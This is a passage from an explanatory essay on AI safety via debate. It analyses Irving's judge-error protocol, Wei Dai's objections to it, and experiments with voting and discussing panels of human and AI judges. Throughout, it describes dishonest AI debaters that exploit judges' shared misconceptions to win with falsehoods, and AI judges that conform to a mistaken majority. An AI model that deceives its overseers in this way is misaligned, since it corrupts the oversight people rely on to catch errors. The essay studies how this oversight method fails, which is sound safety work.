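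The difficulty is that Cliff must think of everything in advance. An honest Bob must foresee which of the judge's false beliefs Alice will use, and he may not realise that anyone doubts supersonic airliners existed. Irving suggests that it might be possible to build up Cliff's rule gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how, because different branches can lead to the same questions. He is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. They could then consider only sets of errors with reasonably short descriptions. A misconception may be easier to handle, since "questions about whether supersonic airliners existed" briefly describes many related errors.

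### Objections to the protocol

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. To measure how often the judge is wrong, a developer needs the right answers, but many of the questions people would have to judge have no independent source of them.

Irving offered two replies. The first is to put more effort into some of the questions, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and to measure how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. The rate of disagreement gives some indication of ε if more effort produces more accurate answers and the developer knows μ, though Irving concedes that μ is hard to know. The experts must also not share the judge's misconceptions.

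Irving's second reply is that the developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on a useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He says this option "isn't amazing", and it leaves Wei Dai's question open because the procedure finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but the judge's actual error rate may be higher.

Wei Dai also argued that a small ε may give Bob too much power. His analogy replaces the human judge with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any computer program will stop. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ gives all programs equal weight. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to the one under debate, so Bob can mark all of them and stay below ε. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

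The same problem arises in the supersonic debate. Suppose that μ covers a million everyday questions and ε is 0.1%, which allows Bob to mark a thousand. Probably far fewer than a thousand of them relate to supersonic passenger flights. An honest Bob needs to mark these questions to correct the judge's misconception, but a dishonest Bob can mark the same ones and make the truth impossible to establish. Wei Dai asked whether his objection was right to assume that Bob chooses the rule after seeing the question under debate. In the version with Cliff, the question comes before the copy, so it seems that Bob does.

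Irving's reply to Wei Dai discusses how to set ε but doesn't address this second objection. One possible answer is to measure ε against the questions that the debaters actually reach. If a tenth of those concern supersonic flight, Bob can't mark them all with an ε of 1%. But for the same reason, an honest Bob can't correct a judge who is wrong about all of them. Claim G would be false for that judge, and the protocol would guarantee nothing. A misconception is therefore a problem under either measure, because any share of related questions small enough for Bob to correct is also small enough for him to falsify.

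Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed theory of human error than a single error rate ε. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and these mistakes tend to be fairly random, whereas manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. The error rate also depends on the person and the task. In the supersonic debate, for example, a dishonest debater might find one judge's errors much more useful than another's, even if both judges had the same error rate.

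To find such errors in practice, the forum post *Can we trust the judge?* recommends using methods from cognitive science in tests of debate. It also describes a suggestion by Buhl and colleagues (2025) to train one debater while keeping the other fixed, so that the trained debater learns to expose flaws in the other's answers that a human judge might miss. This could find leaves that a random sample would rarely include.

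No published experiment appears to have tested Irving's protocol with human or AI judges. A first test could use the supersonic questions and the others from the same set, because Carro and colleagues supply the true answer and the false general belief for each one. The experimenters could have honest and dishonest debaters take turns as Bob, vary how many answers he may replace, and count how often each answer survives. If Wei Dai is right, any limit loose enough to stop the false answers will also stop most of the true ones.

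## Several judges instead of one

A developer who can't correct one judge's misconception may be able to add judges who outvote it. If two of three judges know about Concorde, the third judge's belief that supersonic airliners never existed won't change the majority verdict. But if only one judge knows, the other two can outvote the one who is right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata made a theoretical case for juries, and Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of AI models.

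### When a majority beats a single judge

Suppose that each judge is right with probability p, and that one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. A majority of three is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Each judge is right | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 57.6% | 61% | 66% |
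| 70% | 78% | 87% |

A majority vote among several judges is more accurate than a single judge only if the typical judge is right more than half the time. Below 50%, the vote is less accurate, and a larger panel makes the difference larger in either case. In the main human experiment by Carro and colleagues, 41.3% of judges were right before the debate and 57.6% after it. A vote before the debate would therefore have been less accurate than a single judge, while a vote after it should be more accurate because the debate raised accuracy above 50%.

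Average accuracy can hide the questions on which voting fails to help. Suppose that, after a debate, judges are right 85% of the time on half of the questions but only 30% of the time on the other half, where most of them hold a false belief. Their average is 57.5%, almost the same as in the experiment. A majority of three would be right 94% of the time on the easier half and 22% on the harder half, or 58% overall. A majority of seven would be right only 56% of the time overall. A large enough panel would get every question in the easier half right and every question in the harder half wrong. Voting would therefore help a dishonest debater that chose falsehoods most judges believe.

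### Shared errors

The judges in this example make correlated errors. If one of them gets a question wrong, the others probably will too, because it is probably a question about which people share a misconception. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for how correlation limits a panel. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ̄, the variance of the panel's error is

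ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ̄] ÷ K.

This variance measures how much the share of wrong votes varies from one question to the next. Seven judges cut it to a seventh of its value for one judge when ρ̄ is 0, but when ρ̄ is 1, the expression in brackets equals K and the extra judges don't reduce the variance at all. In the example with the easier and harder questions, ρ̄ is about 0.31, so seven judges reduce the variance only as much as two and a half independent judges would, and even a very large panel would be equivalent to little more than three.

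The formula can't show whether the panel reaches the right verdict. The term ε(1 − ε) is 0.24 whether the judges are wrong 40% or 60% of the time, but voting helps in the first case and hurts in the second. A developer who adds judges to reduce the variance may only make a wrong verdict more consistent.

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small language models as judges of whether a solution to a problem was correct. They formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The juries were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, a jury of three would have been right about 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that the top judges make mostly the same mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes may instead be errors in the program that marked the verdicts, which the researchers acknowledge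 could misread a small fraction of answers.

Those judges were given the reference answer and weren't judging debates, so false beliefs about the world probably caused few of their errors. Models that have to rely on what they learned from similar training text could well share more errors.

### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had each read a debate alone, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had judged the same question, and worked out how each group would have voted. They also tried weighted voting, in which a more confident judge's vote counts for more. The numbers of groups below are converted from the published percentages.

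| General belief of most of the group | Vote right, before and after debate | Weighted vote right, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 24 → 30 of 36 | 26 → 31 of 36 |
| False | 7 → 15 of 36 | 7 → 16 of 36 |
| All groups | 31 → 45 of 72 (43.1% → 62.5%) | 33 → 47 of 72 (45.8% → 65.3%) |

Both overall gains are statistically significant, but they compare votes before and after the debate, so they mostly measure the debate's effect. Among the 216 members, debate corrected 43 and misled 15, a net gain of 13 percentage points. Voting raised the net gain to 19 points.

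Of the 324 people who read a debate alone, 58.6% finished with the right answer. If their errors were independent, groups of three would vote for the right answer about 63% of the time, and the actual figure was 62.5%. But with 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the result doesn't establish that people's errors are independent, or even that a vote beats a single judge. Weighted voting was right in only two more groups than ordinary voting.

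Voting seems to have helped only when most of the group held the true general belief. Single judges with that belief were right 70% of the time after a debate, and groups in which they were the majority were right 83% of the time. For the false belief, the figures were 44% for single judges and 42% for groups, which sided with the dishonest debater in 21 of 36 votes.

Whether a vote of randomly chosen judges helps therefore depends on how common the misconception is. By the earlier estimate from the main experiment, a false answer wins more than half of its debates only if over 78% of judges hold the false general belief, so voting helps only below that threshold. If half of the judges hold the belief, a single judge is right 57% of the time and a majority of seven is right 66% of the time. If 90% hold it, a single judge is right 47% of the time and a majority of seven 43%. The threshold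 would be lower if people held the belief more firmly than these participants did, because fewer of them would change their minds.

Drawing a panel at random from a varied pool would also weaken a debater that adapts to its judge, because the debater would have to persuade most of the panel instead of one person.

### Discussion after the debate

Discussion might work better than voting, because a judge who knows about Concorde could tell the others. Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. The share who were right went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Six people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and seven changed from right to wrong. Participants' average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

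In another experiment, 105 people each talked with two AI models, one assigned to argue for each answer. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose again. Everyone had read the same debate and agreed not to look anything up, so perhaps they had little to tell each other beyond what the debaters had said.

### Panels of copies

An AI panel is easy to assemble from copies of one model. Carro and colleagues used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and put the true general belief in some copies' instructions and the false belief in the rest. The panels split 2–1 or 4–3. Every debate went before both a panel where most judges had the true belief and a panel where most had the false one, so panels that always followed the majority's belief would score 50%.

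With simple voting, the panels came close to doing that. After the debate, panels of three were right 95.5% of the time when the true belief had the majority and 12.1% when the false belief did. Overall, panels of seven were right 56.3% of the time and panels of three 53.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra judges probably added little because the researchers had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so four copies with the same instructions and transcript would mostly have given the same answer.

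Other panels discussed the debate before deciding. The judges set out their main points, replied to one another, and gave final answers. In some panels they had to agree on a single verdict.

| Panel | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, agreement required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
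| Three judges from different models | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven judges from different models | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

For panels that had to agree, the figures show the share of panels that were right. In the two stages before the discussion, a majority vote determines each panel's answer. The other rows show the share of individual judges who were right.

Requiring the judges on a panel to agree significantly reduced accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. The entire net loss came from panels where the majority held the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, while the accuracy of panels with a false majority barely changed. The scoring rule may explain much of the overall drop. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases, or about 16 panels, and the overall drop amounts to 19 panels. A developer could instead treat a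 deadlocked panel as having given no verdict.

Discussion also made the copies conform. When the panels of three didn't have to agree, 25.1% of judges whose post-debate answer was in the minority changed it, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When they did have to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Laddha and colleagues found something similar with judges that criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. Three copies of Qwen3-4B were right 87.0% of the time after discussion, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. The researchers suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to examine, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that had the right answer.

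### When the outnumbered judge is right

In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave way to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three, 25.8% of outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Simple conformity doesn't explain this difference, because it would make both groups give way equally often. A lack of confidence doesn't explain it either, because in panels of three the outnumbered judges with the true belief had been slightly more confident, at 81.5 against 78.7.

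Carro and colleagues say that incorrect views may have been more persuasive, which would count against the 2018 conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, the difference between judges with true beliefs and judges with false ones could be due to chance (p = 0.14). After allowing for how confident each side was, judges with the true belief had about twice the odds of giving way (p = 0.028), but the p-value rises to 0.22 once the researchers adjust for their other tests.

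Carro and colleagues mention another possible explanation. The judges with the false belief may have held it more firmly, even though both beliefs came from the same kind of instruction. A model told to deny what it knows may be keeping up a role, which a model told to believe the truth doesn't have to do. In that case, the result is weak evidence about whether falsehoods are persuasive.

### Panels of different models

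For the mixed panels, the researchers drew judges at random from five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven, which remains significant after adjustment (p = 0.006). In panels of three, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 63.1%, but this is not significant after adjustment (p = 0.10).

Outnumbered judges were also less likely to change their answer if they held the true belief. In the mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of these judges abandoned the right answer, while 27.8% of outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted it. The pattern was reversed in the panels of copies, and the difference between the two kinds of panel is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

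The judges in the mixed panels used different models, but each also had a randomly assigned persona, which the copies didn't have. Carro and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that different models correct one another's errors.

Judges in the mixed panels also seem to have adopted the false beliefs less strongly. Before any debate, 61.3% of judges in the panels of seven were right, compared with 50.5% of the copies. Judges who only half adopt a false belief are easier to correct, and conformity helps a panel in which most judges are already right. Some of the mixed panels' advantage may therefore come from starting with better-informed judges. Their accuracy also fell by 3 points during the debate, which could be due to chance, and half of the gain from discussion only made up for that fall.

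A majority vote without discussion might have done just as well. If seven judges are each right 58.3% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 68% of the time. The researchers didn't test voting in the mixed panels, so we don't know how independent the models' errors were.

### Discarding unsure verdicts

Developers could also keep only the verdicts that judges are sure of. In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, a confidence threshold of 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%, and a threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0%.

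This leaves many cases undecided. At the threshold of 85, only 27.6% of verdicts remained. The figures imply that about 56% of the discarded verdicts were right, so they still had some value. A quarter of the verdicts that passed were still wrong. If those errors came from misconceptions, training would reward the same falsehoods repeatedly, with fewer unsure judges to dilute the effect.

Rahman and colleagues found that their judges of COVID-19 claims were overconfident after debate, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. In the technology experiments, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more were also overconfident, as they were right only 75% of the time. A judge's rating can exaggerate the chance of being right and still help separate better verdicts from worse ones, so the two studies agree more than they may seem to.

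The timing of judges' confidence ratings probably matters. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who were strongly confident before the debate were right 70.7% of the time after it, while those who started with low confidence were right 76.7% of the time. Few judges started with low confidence, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result gives developers no reason to pick judges who feel sure in advance.

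Confidence is also a poor way to weight a mistaken judge's vote. If judges' errors are independent, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the judge's odds of being right. A judge who is right 75% of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and one who is right 56% of the time gets 0.24. People with a false general belief were right about 44% of the time after a debate, which gives a weight of −0.24, so the developer should count their votes for the opposite answer. A confidence rating can't be negative, and in the main experiment these people were slightly more confident than the others.

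For AI judges with an induced false belief, the filter favors wrong answers. In the panel experiments, Carro and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A figure of 50% would mean that confidence was uninformative. Before any discussion, the figure was 83% to 89% for judges with the true belief but only 10% to 37% for judges with the false one.
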